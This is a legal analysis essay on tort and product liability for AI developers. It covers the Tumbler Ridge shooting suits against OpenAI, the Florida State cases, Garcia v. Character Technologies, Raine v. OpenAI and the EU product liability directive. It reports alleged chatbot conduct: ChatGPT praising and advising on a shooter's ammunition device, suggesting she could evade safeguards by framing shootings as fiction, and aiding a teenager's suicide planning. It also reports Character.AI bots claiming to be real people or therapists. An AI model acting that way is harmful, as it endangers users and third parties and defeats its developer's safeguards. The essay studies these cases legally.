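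OpenAI first argued that the victims were suing in the wrong country. In September it told the court that the shooting raised questions about British Columbia's police, schools, gun regulation and mental health treatment, and that most of the evidence was in the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's attorney general replied that OpenAI's decision not to report the shooter was made in the United States. The choice of country could also affect how much the families receive. Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, now at well over C$400,000, and Canadian courts rarely award large punitive damages.

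On December 3 the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to let OpenAI keep the court filings about the chats secret. She found that nobody in British Columbia had asked for secrecy and that much of the material was already public. She allowed redactions of weapons instructions and third parties' names. The complaints were due to become public on December 8, but the complete chat logs remain sealed while the parties negotiate. The public has therefore seen mostly material selected by one side or the other.

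Corley's order concerned only secrecy. As of early December, no court has decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty, whether it was careless or whether it contributed to the deaths. These questions are also undecided in a related Connecticut case, in which Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. In April a federal judge let the lawsuit by Soelberg's estate continue, but he only rejected OpenAI's argument that it duplicated a state lawsuit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

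### Tarasoff and the duty to strangers

A defendant usually has no duty to stop a third party from doing harm, unless the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the victim. The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In August 1969 a Berkeley student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. The officers released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered that no one take the matter further. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

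The California Supreme Court held that when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that might mean warning the victim or calling the police. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

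OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", and that even a therapist's duty depends on a threat to a "readily identifiable person". *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) supports the second point. The county had released a young offender who had said that he would kill a child in his neighborhood, without saying which one. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, including the local police, because he had not threatened an identifiable child. It therefore matters a great deal whether Van Rootselaar had mentioned her old school, or anyone in it, by June 2025.

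Unlike a therapist, OpenAI did not examine Van Rootselaar and had no power to have her committed to a hospital. But the comparison has some basis. Corley wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". OpenAI says ChatGPT recommended professional help to her more than 500 times. The company may also have known more than many therapists do, since it had a written record of everything she had told its product. A court that accepted the comparison would still have to explain why the same duty did not apply to an email provider or a search engine.

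The plaintiffs can avoid this problem if they show that ChatGPT made the shooting more likely, because the special-relationship rule applies only to people who fail to prevent a danger they didn't create. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to catch up with a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the highway and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its broadcast had created the risk, even though the teenagers had done the reckless driving.

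The American magazine *Mother Jones* has reported conversations that would support such a claim. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. It also reportedly told her that she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. If the plaintiffs prove this, OpenAI will look more like the radio station than a bystander. However, the station urged its listeners to race, whereas ChatGPT was answering someone who had raised the subject herself.

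The claim that OpenAI should have called the police rests on facts the company has largely admitted, but the plaintiffs have to persuade a court to recognize a new duty. The claim that ChatGPT encouraged or equipped the shooter fits an established duty, but they have to prove what ChatGPT told her and that it affected what she did.

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), apply the ordinary duty of care to AI developers and argue that a developer without rigorous testing or strong safeguards against misuse faces substantial legal risk. They are less sure about a developer's liability when a third party uses the model to cause harm, and expect states to differ. They suggest that industry bodies publish safety procedures, which courts could compare a developer's conduct with, and that legislators consider clarifying the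 liability rules.

An open standard like this can adapt as the technology changes, but courts decide what it requires only after people have been hurt. The Tumbler Ridge families are asking a court to decide what OpenAI should have done in June 2025. The court will not decide before late 2026, and OpenAI will argue that no one could have told it in June 2025 what the standard required.

Courts can also refuse to impose a duty for policy reasons. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an employer did not owe a duty to a worker's wife who said she had caught COVID-19 through his job. The court accepted that her illness was foreseeable but thought the duty would put too great a burden on employers and the courts. OpenAI could make the same argument against a duty to everyone its users might attack.

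### Was the shooting foreseeable?

Courts ask whether the defendant could foresee roughly this kind of risk from roughly this source. Any large developer can foresee that a few of its users will commit violent crimes. If that were enough, foreseeability would not limit liability at all, because people can misuse a general-purpose model in almost any way. But a plaintiff who had to show that the developer foresaw this particular shooting would almost never win.

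When a crime occurs on business premises, California courts require the crime to have been more foreseeable if the precaution would have been more burdensome. A shopping center does not have to hire guards unless it has strong reason to expect violence, such as similar past attacks. In *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill* (2005), however, a bouncer had noticed hostile stares between two groups of customers and expected a fight. The California Supreme Court held that the bar had to take simple steps to prevent it, even though it might not have had to hire the bouncer. The bar already had a special relationship with its customers, which OpenAI did not have with the children of Tumbler Ridge. If a court finds a duty on some other ground, though, the plaintiffs will argue that OpenAI's investigators were in the bouncer's position and that a phone call is a simple step.

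Canadian law could be less helpful to the plaintiffs. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018), two teenagers took an unlocked car with the keys inside from a garage in Ontario. They crashed it, and the passenger suffered a serious brain injury. Canada's Supreme Court held that the garage owed the passenger no duty of care, because the evidence might show that theft was foreseeable, but not that a thief would drive dangerously and hurt someone. OpenAI might similarly argue that it could foresee disturbing conversations, which are common, but not that this user would act on them. The plaintiffs could reply that the garage had no particular thief in mind, whereas OpenAI's staff had looked at Van Rootselaar's messages and found them serious enough to discuss whether to call the police.

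Hindsight makes the shooting look more predictable than it was. In June 2025 the investigators had a troubling set of messages, and most people who write such messages never shoot anybody. The harm may still have been foreseeable, since the law can require precautions against an event that will probably not happen. But a jury should consider how likely an attack looked at the time.

### What OpenAI might have done wrong

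The plaintiffs criticize OpenAI for what ChatGPT said, for deciding not to call the police, and for failing to keep Van Rootselaar off the service. Preventing each would have required a different precaution.

The newly released filings concern ChatGPT's replies to the Tumbler Ridge shooter. In a 90-page complaint, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for her (Global News, *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*). The filings also describe advice it gave her on the day of the attack (Owen, 2026, *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents*). "Advice" could mean anything from a suggestion to phone a crisis line to help with a weapon, so a court would need to see it in context.

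OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times. If so, the safeguards worked at least some of the time, and a jury could not fairly conclude that OpenAI had built a product that did whatever she asked. But it is hard to judge how well they worked without knowing how many harmful requests ChatGPT answered. If it refused 99% of such requests, 1,800 refusals would mean that about 18 got through. If it refused 60%, about 1,200 did. One useful answer about making a weapon work could also matter more than hundreds of refusals to write a gory story.

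The figure may also hurt OpenAI. A user who has been refused 1,800 times is persistent, and since OpenAI could count the refusals afterwards, it could have counted them as they happened. A rule sending such accounts to a human reviewer would have taken little effort. If many of the refusals came from the second account, the plaintiffs can ask why nobody looked at it. If nearly all came before the ban, the figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT treated her in the months leading up to the shooting. The 500 recommendations to seek help could also support either side, because they suggest both that ChatGPT was acting to protect her and that her distress was easy to detect.

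OpenAI also denies that its updates in the fall of 2025 made violent content easier to get. It says Van Rootselaar received a series of "safe completions", in which a model gives whatever harmless help it can instead of refusing outright. According to OpenAI, she then complained about the updates, said she would use a different AI model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. This is better evidence than the count of refusals because it describes how a determined user reacted to the safeguards. But outsiders have not seen the full record behind OpenAI's account, and her remaining use may include the conversations that matter most.

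The plaintiffs criticize both OpenAI's decision not to call the police in this case and its general policy on when to call them. In April 2026 the company said it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The word "imminent" excludes people who are fantasizing or venting, but also someone who is planning an attack months ahead, which is when the police have the most time to intervene. Van Rootselaar's attack came eight months after the ban, and Poddar's came two months after he spoke to his psychologist.

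Privacy law may partly explain this kind of test. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what electronic communication services can disclose, but allows them to disclose information to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay. A cautious lawyer might doubt that a threat with no date qualified. OpenAI relied on the same statute when it tried to keep the chats sealed, and Corley found that it had not shown that the statute applied to ChatGPT. If the statute doesn't apply, it would not have stopped OpenAI from calling the RCMP.

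Under the Hand formula, the burden of a single call was tiny, and even a small chance of preventing eight deaths would outweigh it. But a policy that required this call would also have required OpenAI to report other users whose messages looked equally alarming, most of whom would never have hurt anybody.

The second account raises the more ordinary question of whether OpenAI took reasonable steps to keep a banned user from returning. A ban achieves little if the banned person can sign up again in a few minutes, and any company that bans people knows that some will try. A company can check new accounts against the phone numbers, payment cards or devices of banned users, or look for the same pattern of conversation. A determined person could get around most of these checks, and requiring identification from every user would burden many innocent people. Cox, the internet provider, was in a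 worse position because it deliberately reactivated customers it had cut off, whereas OpenAI says it did not know about the new account. OpenAI's defense will be much stronger if Van Rootselaar used a false identity and a new device than if she only changed her email address.

OpenAI said in April that it had since strengthened its safeguards and improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. Under the federal rules of evidence, the plaintiffs generally can't use later improvements to prove that the earlier precautions were negligent, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make improvements after an accident. The plaintiffs may be able to use the improvements to show that a precaution was feasible, if OpenAI disputes that.

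### Would a call have prevented it?

Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that British Columbia's lawyers wrote, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." In a negligence case, the plaintiffs need to show that a call probably would have prevented it, not only that it could have.

In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist called the police, who questioned Poddar and let him go, so the main question in the case was whether somebody should also have warned the victim. In Tumbler Ridge, a call would have helped only if the police had taken the report seriously, found Van Rootselaar, and done something with a lasting effect. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize guns from a person who is a danger to others, and can take someone in a mental health crisis to a doctor. She would then have had to stay without a gun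 for the next eight months, or change her mind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was an 80% chance that the police would have investigated properly, a 60% chance that they would then have removed her access to guns or got her into treatment, and a 70% chance that this would have lasted until February. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is 34% (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7). The families would then lose on causation, even though a one-in-three chance of saving eight people would clearly have justified a phone call. Some American states compensate patients whose doctors deprived them of a chance of recovery below 50%, but they have mostly confined this to medical cases.

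The plaintiffs may be able to offer stronger evidence than these numbers. They can find out what the RCMP knew about Van Rootselaar, how she got her weapons, and what officers usually do with such reports. This evidence could equally help OpenAI if it shows that other institutions also had chances to intervene. OpenAI's argument for moving the cases already suggests this defense.

Causation is no easier to prove for the other alleged failures. If OpenAI had blocked the second account, Van Rootselaar might have turned to another company's model, as she said she would, or to an open-weight model on her own computer. If ChatGPT had refused every violent request, she might still have carried out the attack. The families would have a better case if they could connect a particular reply to the weapons she used or to her decision to attack. California courts require the defendant's conduct to be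 a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only cause or the main one.

People who lost a child or suffered gunshot wounds can easily show damage, the element that could defeat the hospital's claim in the fraud example. British Columbia may have more difficulty because most of its claim is for public spending, and American courts have often refused to let governments recover the cost of public services from the person whose carelessness made them necessary. The province's best argument may be for the school building, but the authorities are replacing it because of what happened there, which is not property damage in the usual sense.

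### The case against a broad duty to report

A duty to report threats would affect many people who are not dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users, and that 50 of them will commit a serious attack next year after discussing it with the chatbot. If the developer sets a high threshold for telling the police, it catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the other users. If it sets a low threshold, it catches 45 but wrongly reports one in 10,000.

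| Threshold | Attackers reported | Other users reported | Other users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 5,000 | 125 |
| Low | 45 | 50,000 | About 1,110 |

Both thresholds are extremely accurate by ordinary standards, but attackers are so rare that nearly all the people reported are harmless. The low threshold would identify five more attackers, but it would also send the police to another 45,000 people, including novelists, people with intrusive thoughts, and teenagers making bad jokes. Some of them would be in a mental health crisis when armed officers arrived. The police would also have less time for each report, so the low threshold might stop fewer attacks than the high one.

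Fear of being reported could also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts, including people whom a chatbot might have persuaded to seek help. The dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made a similar argument about therapy, and there is some evidence that he was right. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states with different rules and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had increased homicides by about 5%. Edwards suggested that patients may hide their intentions or therapists may avoid dangerous patients. The effect of one legal rule on homicide is difficult to isolate, and a chatbot does not replace a course of treatment. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that more reporting means fewer deaths.

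Kwon says that OpenAI's teams try to recognize warning signs while protecting users' privacy, with advice from experts in mental health and law enforcement. Tim Marple, who worked on the company's investigations team in 2024, objects that AI companies make these judgments without independent oversight. He told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine the safety systems. Even if a company is trying hard to balance safety and privacy, the public may have good reason to want somebody else to set the threshold.

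The arguments about false alarms are much weaker against a narrow duty to report a threat once a company's own reviewers have found it credible and recommended reporting it. If the plaintiffs are right, trained investigators had already reached that conclusion after reading Van Rootselaar's messages. Such a duty would not require a company to search for more threats or report every disturbing conversation. It would, however, give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers or discourage them from writing down what they think. A legislature could reduce that problem by requiring large developers to have a competent review process and protecting them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith. A court deciding a single negligence case has much less power to design such a system.

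### The Florida State University lawsuits

In April 2025, ten months before Tumbler Ridge, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. The family of one victim is suing OpenAI in federal court in *Joshi*, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, and other plaintiffs have brought similar cases.

These claims depend more heavily on what ChatGPT said. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anybody, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument is easier to make here than in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account. The Florida plaintiffs might answer that OpenAI's software had processed every message. That would raise the same question Goldman raised about Meta, which is when a company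 knows what its software has processed.

The duty-to-warn theory also faces an unfavorable precedent in Florida, where an appeal court refused in 1991 to follow *Tarasoff* by holding a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn. But the Florida Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a company whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk must take care to protect people within it. The plaintiffs are therefore better off arguing that ChatGPT added to the danger than that OpenAI failed to act.

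OpenAI responds that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product that could have a defect, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The argument about information has some merit, since a library is not liable because a murderer consulted its books, and facts that are harmless to most readers may be useful to one criminal. If ChatGPT only told the gunman things he could have quickly found with a search engine, the plaintiffs would also struggle to show that its answers made any difference.

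One victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The closest precedent may be *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), about a manual for contract killers called *Hit Man*. A man followed its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland, and their relatives sued the publisher. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI has made no similar concession.

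Unlike a book, ChatGPT composes each answer for one person and can take account of what that person has already said, which helps the plaintiffs. The publisher of *Hit Man* sold the same text to everyone and knew nothing about the reader. A question about when a building is busiest is innocent from a visitor, but not from somebody who has just asked how to load a shotgun. A reasonable developer might be expected to train its model to detect that combination, much as monitoring the forged supplier emails together could have caught them.

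Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on the state's behalf in June 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, without warning users that it could be dangerous. OpenAI tried to keep the case in federal court, but a judge sent it back to the Florida courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling decided only which court should hear the claims. Uthmeier is also conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State shooting.

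On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had additional safety measures in place, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). He wants third parties to provide the guardrails and the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

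A consumer-protection case avoids some of the hardest parts of a negligence claim. The state can focus on what OpenAI told its customers, without proving that the company owed a duty to the people who were shot or that a different answer from ChatGPT would have saved them. But a company can fix a misleading advertisement by changing it. To justify an order stopping the development of new models, Uthmeier will have to connect OpenAI's marketing to a danger that only such an order could prevent.

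## Character.AI and the Raine case: chatbots judged as products

OpenAI has good reason to argue in the Florida cases that ChatGPT is not a product. If it is one, the plaintiffs can sue over what OpenAI built as well as how the company behaved. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* divides product liability claims into manufacturing defects, failures to warn, and design defects. A soda bottle that leaves the factory cracked has a manufacturing defect, whereas a design defect affects every bottle. Design claims matter most for misuse, because a model that writes a fraudster's emails is usually working as its developer built it.

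### How a design-defect claim works

The plaintiff must first show that the chatbot is a product, and courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law did not cover the book's contents, but suggested that software might be different if it failed to work as designed.

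The risk must also be foreseeable. A manufacturer has to consider how people will use its product, including some of the ways they will misuse it. Carmakers, for example, have to design for crashes, even though crashing is not an intended use of a car.

In many states the plaintiff must then identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, and show that its omission made the product "not reasonably safe". This test comes from the Third Restatement, a 1998 summary of product law that the American Law Institute wrote to guide judges. The court must weigh the harm the alternative would prevent against its cost and the usefulness it would sacrifice, so a safer design is not always a reasonable one. A chatbot that refused to write business emails would never help with supplier fraud, but it would be useless to most businesses.

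This is close to the Hand formula. If the hospital proposed the $1.5 million fraud filter as its alternative design, and the filter would prevent only $1.2 million in expected losses, the model would be reasonably safe without it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay skeptical of broad liability, describes the 1998 test as "more like negligence" than strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays no matter how careful it was.

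A design claim differs mainly in that it concerns the product more than the people who made it. A developer may have sold a defective model even if its engineers were conscientious, and it has a defense to the design claim if no feasible design would have been safer, even if its managers ignored every warning. The victim may therefore be able to win without internal emails like those that helped defeat Cox's safe-harbor defense.

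The burden of proof can also differ. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that a design caused injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A plaintiff can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If nobody can establish whether the yearly chance of fraud is 5% or 20%, the developer could lose under California's rule and win under the Third Restatement. The hospital would still struggle to recover its losses, because product liability law, like negligence law, generally does not cover purely financial loss.

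### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. The app let users talk to chatbots playing characters, and he became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbots insisted they were real people, that some posed as therapists, and that the app had no effective age check.

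On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about what the characters said, but Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

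Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks this distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss defects in such an app without discussing what its characters say. He also argues that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, so the lack of them could never be a defect. That argument has been weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites, though the Court did not consider chatbots.

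The first objection is harder to answer in misuse cases. A developer's failure to keep banned users out or review flagged accounts looks like a design problem. Refusal training is harder to treat that way, because its purpose is to change what the model says. If the hospital complained that the model should have refused to write the forged email, the developer would answer that this was a complaint about the words, as in the mushroom case.

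The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. Conway let them rely on their users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Goldman replies that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the real question is who the speaker was. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls Conway's analysis cursory in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) and warns that early rulings on a new medium can become defaults for decades. If a higher court held that the output was speech, claims about age checks might survive more easily than claims about particular replies.

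The part of the ruling about Google matters most to developers who license their models. Google's employees had built the original technology, and Google supplied cloud computing to Character.AI. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, much as a company that supplies brakes can be liable for a car. Goldman fears that any company licensing a language model could become strictly liable for whatever its customers build, and would respond by offering only its own products. But Garcia had alleged that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. A developer that only sold access to a standard model could argue that it had not taken part in the integration. It could still be liable, though, if the model itself was defective.

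In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. No jury considered Character.AI's design, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling.

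Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" and that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to the company's intellectual property. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, so lawsuits were at most part of the reason. A claim against a bankrupt app company may be worth little to future victims, so claims against the model's supplier matter more.

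### The social media verdicts

Juries have considered similar design claims against social media companies. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta broke the state's consumer-protection law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) newsletter *April 2026* (2026). The jury found that Meta had failed to restrict the distribution of child sexual abuse material, deliberately made its platform addictive, and called it safe for children despite known risks. The next day, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for severe mental distress caused by their platforms' design, including infinite scrolling and algorithmic recommendations. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, puts the social media verdicts at $375 million. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

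In 2023, the judge managing the California cases dismissed the strict product-liability claims because she did not think the apps fitted the traditional idea of a product, though FPF describes the later verdict as resting on both product liability and negligence. She let the negligence claims continue, and the jury considered whether the companies had designed their apps carelessly. The plaintiff could therefore challenge the companies' design choices without proving that an app is a product. People suing AI companies may be able to do the same, even if a court rules that the AI is not a product.

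The verdicts avoided section 230 because the plaintiffs challenged features that the companies had built. FPF points out that features are harder to separate from speech in chatbots, where the product is arguably the speech itself. The finding about abuse material is closest to downstream misuse, since criminals had distributed it. Infinite scrolling worked on users as Meta intended, so the finding that it was harmful gives less guidance about a model that a fraudster misuses.

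State attorneys general have applied the approach to AI. Eight of them sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases on October 14, 2026, two months after Meta settled with the states. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. They also say ChatGPT told him he could get information it would otherwise withhold by saying the information was for a story.

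In its formal response that November, OpenAI said that, to the extent his death had a "cause", it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had evaded its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family's complaint quoted selectively from the chats and the court needed "the full picture".

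No court has ruled on this defense. In January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered *Raine* coordinated with other California lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

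"Unforeseeable" is the important word in OpenAI's list, because misuse that a manufacturer should have expected does not excuse a defect, even if the misuse is illegal. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a Georgia driver was allegedly using Snapchat's "speed filter", which displayed how fast she was moving, when she hit another car at over 100 miles an hour and left its driver with brain damage. Snapchat's maker had warned users not to use the filter while driving. The Georgia Supreme Court held that a manufacturer's duty to design against foreseeable risks can extend to dangerous misuse by a third party. It sent the case back without deciding whether the filter was defective.

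OpenAI could plainly foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT and that some would ask it about suicide. Its terms of use are evidence of this, since companies rarely prohibit things they do not expect anyone to do. ChatGPT's 100 suggestions to seek help may count in OpenAI's favor on the separate question of whether the product was defective.

The family still needs to show what a safer ChatGPT would have done. It might have ended conversations about suicide methods, sent repeated warning signs to a human reviewer, or alerted a parent. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam's death. Since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California courts have allowed plaintiffs to use such later improvements as evidence of a defect in strict product-liability cases, though not in ordinary negligence cases. But the improvement also has to work. In October 2026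 the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). OpenAI could use such results to argue that nobody yet has a reliable alternative design, though the family could reply that even an imperfect one would have improved their son's chances.

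### When terms and evasion should count

A prohibition in the terms of use works much like a warning, which is useful mainly to people who want to avoid the danger. A hospital that reads "do not use this model to calculate drug doses" can choose another product, but a fraudster gains no useful information from "do not commit fraud." The Third Restatement does not generally let a manufacturer substitute a warning for a safer design it could reasonably have adopted. A developer should therefore get more credit for terms that inform a competent deployer of a limitation, and little for terms that only forbid wrongdoing.

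Terms of use should matter even less when the victim is a bystander. The hospital never agreed to anything with the developer, so the fraudster's breach of contract cannot take away the hospital's claim. The coordinated California cases include one over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, who was also a bystander. When the user is the victim, California juries can reduce damages for the user's own fault, even in a strict-liability case. They would have to judge Adam Raine by the standard of a boy his age. Because he was in a mental health crisis, he may also have been the sort of user the safeguards were meant to protect.

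The harder it was for a user to evade a safeguard, the more the evasion should count in the developer's favor. If ChatGPT withheld dangerous information until a teenager said he was writing a story, the safeguard had an obvious flaw that the company should have tested for. The company's position is worse if the model suggested the excuse. A developer would have a much better defense if the user had spent weeks combining technical tricks that no researcher had published, because there may have been no feasible design that would have stopped him.

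Courts faced an older version of this problem when owners removed the safety guards from machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though the manufacturer knew the factory was altering its machines. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old had lost his hand in a meat grinder after somebody removed its guard. The same court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn users about the danger. Courts in many other states are less lenient with manufacturers and ask whether the alteration was foreseeable.

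The New York approach would greatly help the developer of an open-weight model, because someone who retrains the model to stop refusing harmful requests has, in effect, cut a hole in the safety gate. But a machine's guard usually takes some effort to remove, and each factory has to remove its own, while one person can strip a model's refusals and post the altered copy for thousands of others. Under a foreseeability rule, the developer would have to explain why it relied on a safeguard it knew people would remove.

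### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems. The preamble also excludes information as such, including the contents of media files and e-books. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product after a reader followed its mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on her foot for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice would raise a harder question, because its maker sells the software that produces the advice.

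Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A victim does not have to prove carelessness or propose an alternative design. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the preamble includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the predictable behavior of children. This rule would help a family like the Raines more than it would help the victim of a deliberate crime.

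Under a separate rule, the role of a criminal or other third party in causing damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed. The preamble gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A court would still have to find a defect, and could decide that people are not entitled to expect a general writing tool to recognize every fraud.

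The directive also helps victims who cannot inspect a model. Once a victim presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with limits to protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company does not disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

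A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with existing scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may restrict this defense. The test is objective and based on the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a developer cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors had the same weakness. If researchers had published a way round a model's safeguards, the defense would probably fail. The relevant period also continues after release for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example through updates. A developer that hosts its own model may therefore have to fix weaknesses that nobody knew about at launch.

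The directive would not help the hospital, because only individuals can claim. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data they use professionally. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

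### The AI LEAD Act and California's AB 316

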